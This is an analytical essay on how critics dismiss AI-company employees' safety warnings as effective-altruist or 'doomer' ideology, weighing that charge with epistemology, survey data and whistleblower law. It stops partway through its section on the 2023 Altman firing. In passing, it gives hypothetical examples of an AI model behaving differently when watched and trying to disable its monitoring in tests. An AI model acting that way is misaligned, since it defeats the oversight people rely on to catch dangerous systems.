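# Dismissing AI employees' warnings as effective-altruist or "doomer" ideology

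## The charge and the people it is made against

Since late 2023, employees and directors of artificial-intelligence companies have repeatedly said in public that the technology, or the company they work for, is dangerous. Critics often respond by describing the speaker rather than addressing the warning. They call the speaker an effective altruist or a "doomer", and say that people with that outlook see catastrophe everywhere. In mid-September 2026, for example, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. The department did not dispute any particular claim about AI in the post. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, a Fortune article by Forlini and Beatrice Nolan (2026), places the post among similar attacks by Trump administration officials, who wanted to prevent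 AI regulation.

The charge emerged in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and many commentators attributed the decision to some directors' ties to effective altruism. It returned in spring 2024, when several of OpenAI's safety staff (employees who work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its AI systems) resigned and criticised the company. In July 2026 insiders issued a joint letter of warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned over safety, and US officials adopted the charge the same month.

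### The movement and its neighbours

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. Forlini traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. In a 2010 blog post, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a charity that fought tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He first leaned towards the tuberculosis charity because he judged an adult's death two or three times worse than an infant's, but he later changed his mind. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, retells the episode from a New York Times investigation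 and finds this sort of arithmetic alienating. An effective altruist would answer that anyone with $10,000 to give makes this comparison anyway, and that it is better to make it openly.

Many effective altruists also hold a related idea, longtermism. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, defines it as the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. To compare actions, longtermists multiply probabilities by numbers of lives. If the future could hold a trillion people, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. Müller and Spielkamp object that these probabilities are personal judgments about unprecedented events, and that a large enough number of future lives will outweigh any present concern, including human rights. They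 do accept that future people matter.

People can fear AI without accepting longtermism, though. A danger that might arrive within ten years threatens people who are alive now, which is bad under any ordinary morality. Longtermism adds a reason to put even a small chance of extinction ahead of everything else.

The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the web forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and they were discussing machine superintelligence long before most computer scientists took it seriously. Yudkowsky believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual tasks) would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with today's understanding, and he wants an indefinite halt to the research. The community overlaps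 heavily with EA, but many effective altruists who donate malaria nets have never read LessWrong.

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative word for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Before the quarrel over AI, people in peak-oil forums were using it around 2008 for those who expected industrial civilisation to collapse, and a gloomy cartoon character on the message board 4chan spread it further from 2018. People in AI circles also use the related term "p(doom)", slang for a person's own estimate of the probability of disaster. Hendrix (2024) recalled in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked attendees at one of his AI forums for theirs.

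Few people called "doomers" like the word. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he gets very angry when people call him one. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, which is sympathetic to worries about AI, keeps the word in quotation marks. A few people accept it cheerfully, including Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show with "doom" in its title. The word also groups together people who want very different things. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a hostile critic of the scene, told Hendrix that even the most extreme doomers want AGI and merely think the world is not ready for it. Someone who wants to build AGI carefully and someone who wants to halt the research can both be called "doomers", even though they disagree about nearly everything a company might do in the short term.

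### Jobs, grants and shares

The ties between these circles and the AI companies go back to the companies' founding. Torres points out in the same interview that two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a long history among people who expected superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find funding. Torres also says that Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community and many from EA, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

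Career advice also steered people towards AI companies. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers adviser, has for years listed safety jobs at the leading companies, and roughly six in ten respondents to the movement's 2024 survey said it was important in getting them involved. The reasoning behind taking such a job is that somebody is going to build these systems, so people who take the danger seriously should work where they are built. Joe Carlsmith made this move in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, the largest funder with roots in the movement, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he describes almost seven years at the funder, on a team that investigated its "worldview" about AI. One early summary of the hypotheses under study was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted a reader who distrusted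 its staff to be able to follow the argument and say where it went wrong. That aim is evidence against calling the worldview an unexamined creed, although the funder chose the people who investigated it.

Money also linked EA to the AI companies. Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and draws mostly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Müller and Spielkamp put its spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky's wife is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then EA's most celebrated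 donor and was later convicted of fraud, led the second in 2022.

More recently, money has begun to flow from Anthropic to effective altruism. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Shultz adds that some employees mean to send part of their donations to EA organisations. This complicates the simple version of the charge, because an effective altruist at Anthropic may have arrived already fearing AI but now also has a reason to keep quiet, since they own stock and may plan to donate the proceeds to a cause.

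People disagree about how far Anthropic is still an EA company. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was very sympathetic to much of effective altruism, and Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she does not identify with the term. Shultz does not believe either of them. The company has since grown past 5,000 employees, and Nolan describes an open break with some of its old allies. More than a hundred protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A critic who treats the movement, the company and the people warning about the company as one bloc has to explain why some of them were protesting against it.

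### Counting effective altruists

About 2,080 people answered the EA movement's 2024 survey of itself. Of these, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. Some 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right, which helps to explain why a Republican administration finds EA a convenient opponent. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that around 70% of the roughly 1,850 people who answered the questions on priorities rated AI risk a top or near-top priority. Around 70% said the same of global health and poverty, though AI was slightly more often the single top choice. Membership is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to whether someone worries about AI, since about three in ten did not put it near the top.

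Critics can fairly cite two further results. Depth of involvement in EA was the strongest predictor of a respondent's priorities, with more deeply involved respondents rating AI risk higher. Respondents who said they defer to mainstream experts were also less likely to prioritise AI. Both results fit a group that relies on its own judgment about AI, but they also fit the explanation that people who already worry about AI get more involved in EA. A one-off correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the respondents volunteered, so nobody knows how well they represent the movement.

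For someone weighing a warning, though, the relevant figure is the share of warners who are effective altruists, not the share of employees. If 250 of a company's 5,000 employees are effective altruists, and so are 15 of the 20 who issue warnings, the movement accounts for 5% of the staff but 75% of the warners. A spokesman who quotes the 5% doesn't answer the charge, and a critic elsewhere who says "that place is full of effective altruists" hasn't shown that the people who spoke up are among them. Surveys of the movement don't provide either figure, because they count members and not warnings.

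Even the 75% figure would need careful interpretation because of a selection effect, a distortion that comes from how people got into a group. Worried people seek out safety jobs, and people in those jobs receive the results of dangerous-capability tests. The share of effective altruists among the warners would therefore be high whether their beliefs made them imagine dangers or their jobs made them the first to see real ones.

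### How the community forms its views

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues, is the fullest outside description of the field and the closest thing to an ethnography of it. Beginning in 2022, they studied how the "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, develops and sustains itself. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the team started from the FTX Future Fund, through which Bankman-Fried made grants. They then studied four areas of the community's work: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

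Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping movements had merged into one community, held together by recruitment and research that reinforce each other. The paper opens with an imaginary computer-science student who joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company, reads safety papers on the forums in the evening, and eventually notices that the people behind all these choices are also shaping what governments and journalists think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues say that this comes close to a real career path. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed said that recruits came mainly from computing, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some philosophers, and that they read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. Ahmed also said that researchers posted their work on forums without peer review, and that others built on it at once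 because everyone felt the matter was urgent.

It was not always clear who belonged to the community. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer-science professors used Future Fund money to take a term off from teaching and thought of it as just another grant, and that people in EA-branded clothing would say they liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. Less innocently, Ahmed and some colleagues had seen forum posts that advised against mentioning a project's connection to EA.

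This is good evidence that people in AI safety come to their views through shared channels, but much weaker evidence about what they see once they work at a company. It comes from the community's public activity: forums, forecasts, papers and prizes. The interviews with its members belong to separate research, and Ahmed was still presenting preliminary findings from that work in May 2025, according to UC Santa Cruz (2025). Ahmed also takes a side in the dispute and wants policymakers to spend their time on present harms instead of speculative ones. That position is relevant, but it would be odd to dismiss the observations because of it, since the dispute is about whether people may dismiss testimony for such reasons.

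People inside the field make some of the same complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with seventeen safety experts, who were more divided than an outsider might guess. Several faulted their own field for insularity and too little independent thought. All of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so these are disagreements among people who share the basic concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, researchers left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. One likely loss is outside checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reviewed ten papers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems keep to human goals) and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an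 external stress test of its main claim, though nine properly discussed their own limitations. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and by Navaie's own interval the true rate of outside checking could be as high as 28%, but such checking is unlikely to be common.

### The same charge from opposed camps

People who agree on little else make this charge. One camp wants AI to develop faster. The investor Marc Andreessen, in a manifesto of October 2023, listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he regards as enemies of technology. A month later Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the board's decision to fire Altman on a "religion" of effective altruism. The administration's officials are also in this camp, mainly because they fear losing ground to China.

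The other camp thinks the companies should not be trying to build AGI at all. Its best-known text is a 2024 paper by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on the "TESCREAL bundle", a term they coined. *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older ideas about remaking the human body, merging with machines or settling space. Gebru and Torres argue that the push for AGI rests on these ideologies, that the ideologies descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and that their adherents use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability for the harm their systems do. They want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead, for which engineers can write real safety protocols.

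Others on the same side have joined in. Jeff Jarvis, a writer on journalism and the internet, has used the acronym against both doomsayers and boosters. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in the New Republic, describes EA as an excuse Silicon Valley's rich found for their own wealth and power. Torres has since gone further. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls EA a dangerous cult and Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

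The two camps both blame effective altruists but agree on hardly anything they did, so their agreement deserves less weight than agreement between opponents usually does. The investors see effective altruists as outsiders who got into AI companies and tried to stop them. Torres and Gebru say that the same people started the companies and that talk of extinction is part of how they sell AGI. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because if the fear of catastrophe is good advertising, it is hard to see why investors are so keen to be rid of it. Ahmed told Hendrix in 2024 that American policymakers fear criticism of technology because they associate technology so closely with progress and national dominance. That description fits the Department of War's post two years later fairly well.

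Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the TESCREAL label is informative. Gebru and Torres apply it to both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and Andreessen, who regards slowing it as a wrong against humanity. The label therefore cannot predict whether someone will issue a warning, let alone whether the warning is exaggerated. Torres also concedes, in conversation with Hendrix, that many people at AGI companies do not share the ideology or do not know how close they are to it. The ideology may well explain why those companies exist, but it explains very little about one engineer's statement about one product.

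### Four claims inside the charge

People who say "that's just EA talking" may mean any of four things, with different consequences. The first question is whether the listener is supposed to discount the warning or dismiss it. Discounting a statement means giving it less weight because of who makes it, and dismissing it means giving it no weight for that reason. Everybody discounts, and rightly, since a car dealer's praise for a used car should count for less than a mechanic's, but dismissal requires much more justification.

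The charge can mean that the warner is biased by a worldview, a set of background beliefs and values that shapes which dangers a person looks for and how they interpret ambiguous evidence. The argument is that the warner already held the worldview, that the evidence at the company was ambiguous, and that the warner saw danger in it because of the worldview, so the warning is better evidence about the speaker than about AI. A worldview can greatly influence a forecast such as "These systems will probably escape our control within ten years", but very little of a report such as "The company released the model before its testers had finished" depends on one. If the premises hold, they justify giving a warning less weight, and more so for forecasts than for reports of events. Dismissing it entirely would also require showing that the person would have said the same thing whatever they had seen,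 which their membership in a group doesn't establish. The same argument applies to an executive with stock options who finds the evidence reassuring.

The charge can also mean that the warners' agreement is one opinion repeated. Two sources are independent if, when we already know whether a claim is true, learning what one says doesn't help us predict what the other will say. Warners who learned to think about AI from the same books and forums are not fully independent, so a hundred of them corroborate a claim less than a hundred strangers would. Of the four claims, this one has the best evidence, much of it from Ahmed and colleagues. It justifies counting the hundred as fewer sources, in the extreme case as one, but that one still deserves the weight of a single informed person. What they agree about also matters. Two colleagues who each watched the same test fail are reporting what they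 saw, even if they have read the same books.

Another version of the charge alleges a coordinated campaign, in which funders or organisers decide who speaks, when, and with what message, and the public takes the result for spontaneous testimony. Grants and fellowships show that the means exist. Müller and Spielkamp mention an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a fellow in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, later one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. But the means don't prove that anyone planned a campaign, and people who have read the same things can agree without anyone arranging it. Coordination is also ordinary. Doctors coordinate when they sign a joint letter warning about a drug, and this is no evidence that the drug is safe. Proof of a campaign would justify giving less weight to the timing and number of the warnings, and less still if the organisers hid their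 part in it, which is why the forum advice to play down EA connections damages the movement. It would justify dismissing the warnings only if the speakers were saying things they did not believe or had no way of knowing.

The last claim is that the warners' aims are bad. Critics variously say the warners want power over a rival industry, rules that protect their own company, or a future in which machines or redesigned people replace the present kind. They conclude that the public should not follow the warners. This can be a sound reason to distrust the warners' recommendations, since a recommendation depends on what the adviser is trying to bring about. For example, Torres notes that in some longtermist writing an "existential catastrophe" includes any future in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential. A reader who hears the phrase should therefore ask which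 catastrophe the speaker means. Bad aims affect the credibility of factual statements only as a motive to lie or shade the truth, and then they justify discounting those statements until someone checks them. They have no bearing on whether a test failed, and they cannot justify dismissing a report that an outsider could verify from the company's own records.

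## When the origin of a belief counts against it

When people dismiss an AI employee's warning as biased, they usually say some version of "you only believe that because of your community". People say the same about religious and political beliefs, and philosophers have worked out fairly precisely when it should trouble anyone. It can be a mistake in reasoning or a good argument, and the two are easy to confuse because both start from the belief's origin.

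### Fallacies about origins

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting or accepting a claim solely because of how someone came to believe it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates it with the suggestion that Karl Marx arrived at his views on alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the suggestion is right, Marx gave reasons for those views, and a critic still has to find something wrong with them. Kahane also describes how writers come to make this mistake: they propose a surprising cause for a view, start treating the proposal as established, and then conclude that the view is discredited. A critic makes the same mistake by dismissing an engineer's warning solely because the engineer once took career advice from effective altruists.

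An ad hominem argument targets a person instead of the person's claim. Textbooks call it "circumstantial" when it cites the person's situation, such as a job or a membership. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote at length on these arguments, treated accusations of bias as a separate kind and used "circumstantial" only for the complaint that someone's conduct does not fit their argument, as when a child told not to smoke points out that the parent smokes. "You say AI could kill everyone, but you took a salary from a company that builds it" is circumstantial in Walton's sense. Walton did not think such arguments were always fallacious, and this one raises a fair question about sincerity, but it does not show that the warning is wrong, just as the parent's smoking does not make the advice wrong.

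C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, invented the word "Bulverism" in 1941 for a habit he kept meeting in debates, in which a critic assumes that a belief is wrong and goes straight to explaining why someone holds it. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, aged five, hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, which Euclid proved. His mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man. Lewis had no objection to looking for the psychological causes of an error, but he thought a critic first had to show by logic that there was one.

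### The belief pill

A debunking argument also starts from the origin of a belief, but its conclusion is more modest: the believer lacks good grounds, whether or not the belief is true. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce, who was arguing that evolution undermines our moral beliefs. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes it and then takes the reasoning apart. Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. Someone who has gone through life believing that he lost discovers that somebody once slipped them the second pill. Napoleon did lose, but this person now has no business being sure of it until they look it up. With every step written out, the argument runs:

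1. A certain process produced the belief.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The believer has no other grounds for it.
4. So the believer is not justified in holding it.

Anyone who goes on to conclude that the belief is false has committed the genetic fallacy after all.

Another of Joyce's examples is closer to the charge against AI staff. John thinks Sally is out to get him. His psychiatrist tells us he is paranoid about her and would think so whatever she did. John's opinion is then no evidence about Sally, although she may still be plotting against him. The example works because the psychiatrist has examined John. A commentator who says a safety researcher would see catastrophe in any test result is making the same kind of claim about the researcher, and needs a comparable basis for it.

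The main difficulty in debunking a belief is showing that it would have arisen even if it were false. Debunkers often show only that they can explain the belief without assuming it is true, and Sinclair shows that this is not enough. We are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise doesn't cause that belief. Forecasts about AI aren't caused by the events they predict either, so if this were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit an investor's optimism about future riches as well as a fear of future catastrophe.

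Sinclair also points out that evolution might explain why humans have moral concepts without explaining why someone judges a particular act to be wrong. Similarly, an engineer may have learned from a web forum that an AI model could behave well only while people are testing it. That doesn't mean the forum determined her conclusion about the model she is working on. Joyce responds by imagining a "concept pill" that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, while random triggers in their surroundings determine which beliefs they form. He is surely right that those beliefs would still be worthless, but his answer works only because the triggers have nothing to do with Napoleon. If the engineer reached her conclusion because she saw in the logs that the model behaved differently when it was being watched, the model's own behavior triggered her belief.

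Some origins make a belief more credible. Sinclair contrasts moral judgment, which Joyce thinks evolved to make people cooperate, with our ability to judge where boulders are, which evolved partly because it was accurate. Drivers listen to a mechanic's warning about their brakes because it comes from years in the trade. So the critic has to show that reading about AI risk for years is more like taking a pill than like training as a mechanic. Membership in effective altruism is not fully like a pill, since many members do not put AI near the top of their priorities.

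### Good independent reason

The word "because" can introduce a cause of a belief, the person's grounds for it, or both. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because of a memory, which is both the cause of the belief and the grounds for it. "She thinks the model is dangerous because she worked on the safety team" is ambiguous in the same way. She may have picked up an attitude from the team, or she may have seen the test results while working there.

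*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an influence on a belief as irrelevant if it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Its main example is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by their meaning and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups had heard the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

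Vavova thinks only some such influences undermine a belief. All our beliefs are subject to some, so otherwise we would have to give up nearly everything we believe. To separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones, she imagines an experiment. Volunteers watch a video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill old people. Afterwards the experimenters tell them that half the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers misread the data. A volunteer who came away convinced that pet therapy works can't use that belief to show that her video had no cues, because there is a 50% chance that it did and the belief is what's in doubt. The experimenter might have been primed too, but has no evidence of it and so needn't worry.

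Her rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason can't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. So a safety researcher can't answer the charge by saying, "Luckily, I joined the community that turned out to be right about AI," and a critic can't cite effective altruists' belief that AI is dangerous as evidence that they have poor judgment about AI.

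Critics do have some independent reasons. Navaie's small pilot found few outside checks on alignment papers, and anyone can accept that finding without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. Vavova, discussing what might have influenced Cohen, suggests that students may be swayed by a charismatic teacher. She allows that such figures could have more power in a small, concentrated community than in a scattered one, and AI safety began as a small community with a few famous writers. But these reasons support only some loss of confidence in the community's shared opinions, depending on how strong the influence was. In the pet-therapy case, a 30% chance of having been primed would call for less revision than a 70% chance.

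Vavova rejects any general demand that people prove they have not been misled, because nobody could meet it. White had worried that any requirement for independent support would lead to general scepticism, in which people would have to show from scratch that they were not brains in vats. Vavova answers that we should revise our beliefs when we have evidence of error, but not merely because we lack a guarantee against it. The burden of proof therefore falls on critics who say that the warners' community distorts their judgment, not on the warners.

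Some philosophers hold that one body of evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion. If so, a difference in background could lead two engineers to disagree about whether an ambiguous test result is alarming, without either having reasoned badly. Vavova accepts that this may be so, but notes that bias could still make a person break their own standards. An engineer who demands three replications of a reassuring result and none of a frightening one is reasoning badly whether or not those philosophers are right, and colleagues can find the problem by comparing how she treated the two results.

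### Arguments and testimony

All this concerns how believers should judge their own beliefs, but the public has to judge somebody else's. Listeners can evaluate an argument by examining its premises and checking whether the conclusion follows, but with testimony they have to take the speaker's word for something they did not see.

In the 1960s, Ted Kaczynski published theorems about boundary functions. He later killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against industrial technology. His arrest in 1996 gave mathematicians no reason to withdraw the theorems, because readers can check whether each written step of a proof follows from the ones before it.

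Suppose instead that a man with Kaczynski's hatred of technology came out of a closed meeting at an AI company and reported that the chief executive had said, "We'll skip the safety tests." Listeners would have to rely almost entirely on his word. He may have misheard the remark, left out the sentence that followed, or made it up. His fanaticism makes each of these more likely, and nobody outside the room can check what was said as they could check a proof. A sensible listener would therefore give his report less weight than a neutral witness's. If the minutes later turn up and contain the remark, his character no longer matters on this point.

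The origin of a speaker's belief therefore matters to a listener under three conditions:

- The listener has to rely on the speaker's word. A sound proof by a fanatic fails this condition.
- The speaker would have come to believe the claim whether or not it was true. The mechanic fails this one, because good brakes would not have alarmed her.
- The listener has no separate way to check. The report of the meeting meets this condition only until the minutes appear.

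If all three conditions hold completely, the statement is worthless as evidence and the listener may dismiss it. Usually they hold only in part, and the listener should give the statement less weight. Someone with a strong worldview may be somewhat more likely than others to call an ambiguous result dangerous, but still much more likely to do so when the result is bad. Their warning is then still evidence, and its strength depends on how many times more likely they are to give it when the result is bad than when it is ambiguous.

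Real warnings usually mix the two kinds of statement. An employee might write that a model tried to disable its monitoring in a company test, that a model which does this can't safely run unsupervised, and that the company should therefore delay the model's release. The first statement is testimony. Anyone can question the second and see that the recommendation depends on both. The employee's effective altruism has some bearing on whether he described the test fairly, but not on whether a model that disables its monitoring can safely run unsupervised.

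### Judging what one cannot follow

This contrast assumes a listener who can tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound. Most people can't do that with a technical paper. A congressional aide who gets forty pages on how training might produce a deceptive model will not spot a flaw on page 23. In effect, the aide is relying on testimony from clever people who understand the subject and say there is a danger. The paper's persuasiveness isn't much help either, because able philosophers make compelling cases for their views even when the views are false, as White observes in a passage that Vavova discusses. On this objection, outsiders are always judging the speaker, even when they think they are judging the argument, so the speaker's ideology is always relevant.

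The objection is right about the aide, but other people can read the paper too, including experts who dislike its conclusion and would enjoy refuting it. An outsider who can't follow the mathematics can still find out whether such experts looked, what they objected to, and whether the paper's defenders had an answer. Those experts can't examine what the fanatic reports from the closed meeting, so a published argument is easier to trust than a private report, even for people who understand neither.

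Judging the speaker also involves much more than judging ideology. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman listed five things a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments each expert makes, how many other experts agree, what qualified assessors think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Bias is only one of the five, so an outsider who looks only at whether a warner is an effective altruist ignores most of the available evidence about the warner. Many warnings, such as "the company promised a review and did not hold it," are also not technical, and a layperson can understand them as well as any engineer.

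The objection still carries weight against long-range forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. Nobody can test such forecasts now, the experts disagree, and many of those who have studied the question longest belong to the community under suspicion or work for the companies. Outsiders therefore have to judge the speaker, and a shared worldview is a real reason for caution, though not necessarily for rejecting the forecast. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but does not justify giving it up. Yarandi argues that the discovery then gives the believer a reason to do something about the worry. For a government that has heard an alarming forecast, the obvious step is to pay people outside the community to examine it.

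### The debunker's own belief

In a line that a commenter quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes. But the belief that AI warnings are overblown has causes too. Khosla had money in OpenAI when he blamed effective altruism for Altman's firing. Officials who want to outpace China have a reason to hope that the dangers are small. Executives and staff at AI companies own shares in them. People who think a technology may kill everyone are also less likely to invest in it, so AI investors will mostly be optimists whether or not the technology is dangerous.

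None of this shows that the optimists are wrong, and claiming it does would be Bulverism in the other direction. It does mean the same test applies to them. Would the investor have found the risks small whether or not they were? Can anyone check the investor's claim, or does the public have to take it on trust? *Debunking Biased Thinkers* (Ballantyne 2015) discusses people who discount what industry-funded researchers say against climate change because of the funding. Anyone who approves of that should also discount, to some degree, both a safety researcher on an effective-altruist grant and a company scientist with stock options. Ballantyne also recalls that the philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views despite his colleague Robert Nozick's disagreement, partly because he thought non-rational forces were swaying Nozick, though Nozick could have said the same of him.

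Ideology and financial interest need not reduce a speaker's credibility equally. Money can lead people to say things they do not believe, while a worldview mostly affects what they sincerely believe, so an honest ideologue is a better witness to plain facts than a dishonest shareholder. But a shareholder can sell the shares, and a worldview is harder to give up. Anyone who uses the argument from origins has to weigh the influences on both sides. Where the two sides look about equally compromised, as Oxford and Harvard did to Cohen, the argument favours neither, and the listener has to go back to the evidence about AI.

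### Motive in whistleblower law

Legislators have faced a similar problem, because employers often respond to whistleblowers by attacking their motives. The European Union's main whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Recital 32, in the directive's explanatory preamble, states that a reporter's motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection". The reporter must have had reasonable grounds, given what they knew at the time, to believe that the information was true. This standard protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who knowingly report falsehoods. An engineer who meets it is protected even if she reports a breach because she hates her manager or thinks AI will end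 the world.

Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law protected most disclosures only if the worker made them in good faith. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling against a woman who reasonably believed her allegations but had made them out of personal antagonism. Parliament removed the good-faith condition in 2013, but a tribunal can still cut a whistleblower's compensation by up to a quarter if they made the disclosure in bad faith.

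California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. It protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the matter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which employees can use if they have a good-faith belief. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and these safety staff are the people critics most often accuse of ideology.

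The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect a wider group of workers, including contractors, if they reasonably believed they were reporting a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. In older American statutes, courts have usually split "reasonably believes" into two requirements. The employee must actually hold the belief, and a reasonable person with the same training and facts could have held it too. An employee whose worldview would make any model look deadly could meet the first requirement and fail the second. The court would decide this by comparing the belief with the facts the employee had, and would not need to ask which forums the employee reads.

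These rules determine which employees deserve protection from retaliation, not whether their warnings should be believed. Legislators deliberately protect honest mistakes, because employees who had to be certain before speaking would mostly keep quiet and the authorities would never get the chance to investigate. An employee can therefore win a retaliation case over a report that turns out to be false, so supporters are wrong to cite a win as proof of the danger. The public may also consider an employee's motives when deciding how far to trust a warning, even though an employer can't use those motives as grounds for firing.

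## Ideology as an explanation of the 2023 firing of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive and gave almost no explanation. Investors and journalists soon attributed the decision to the directors' effective altruism, and people kept repeating this explanation after OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman four days later. It is easier to test than most accusations of ideology because a law firm reviewed the events and the main participants later testified under oath.

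The charge is that the directors fired Altman because of effective altruism. If so, the directors with ties to the movement should have started the push to remove him. They should have complained about how fast OpenAI was developing AI or how dangerous its models were, and the other directors should have needed persuading. The board would also have fired an equally ambitious chief executive who told it everything.

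The main rival explanation is that the directors no longer believed what Altman told them and thought they could not oversee the company as a result. If so, the complaints should have started with people who worked with him every day, whatever they thought about AI. They should have concerned contradictory statements and missing information, and people outside the effective-altruism movement should have confirmed them. Both explanations can be partly true, since a director can distrust a chief executive and also believe that trust matters more at an AI company than at most others.

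### The first nine days

The early coverage was fairly cautious. On the Monday after the firing, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, told Fortune's readers that at least two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement, but that it was hard to know how much it had contributed. Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who said that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just burned $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a rude word for someone who wants AI development to slow down.)

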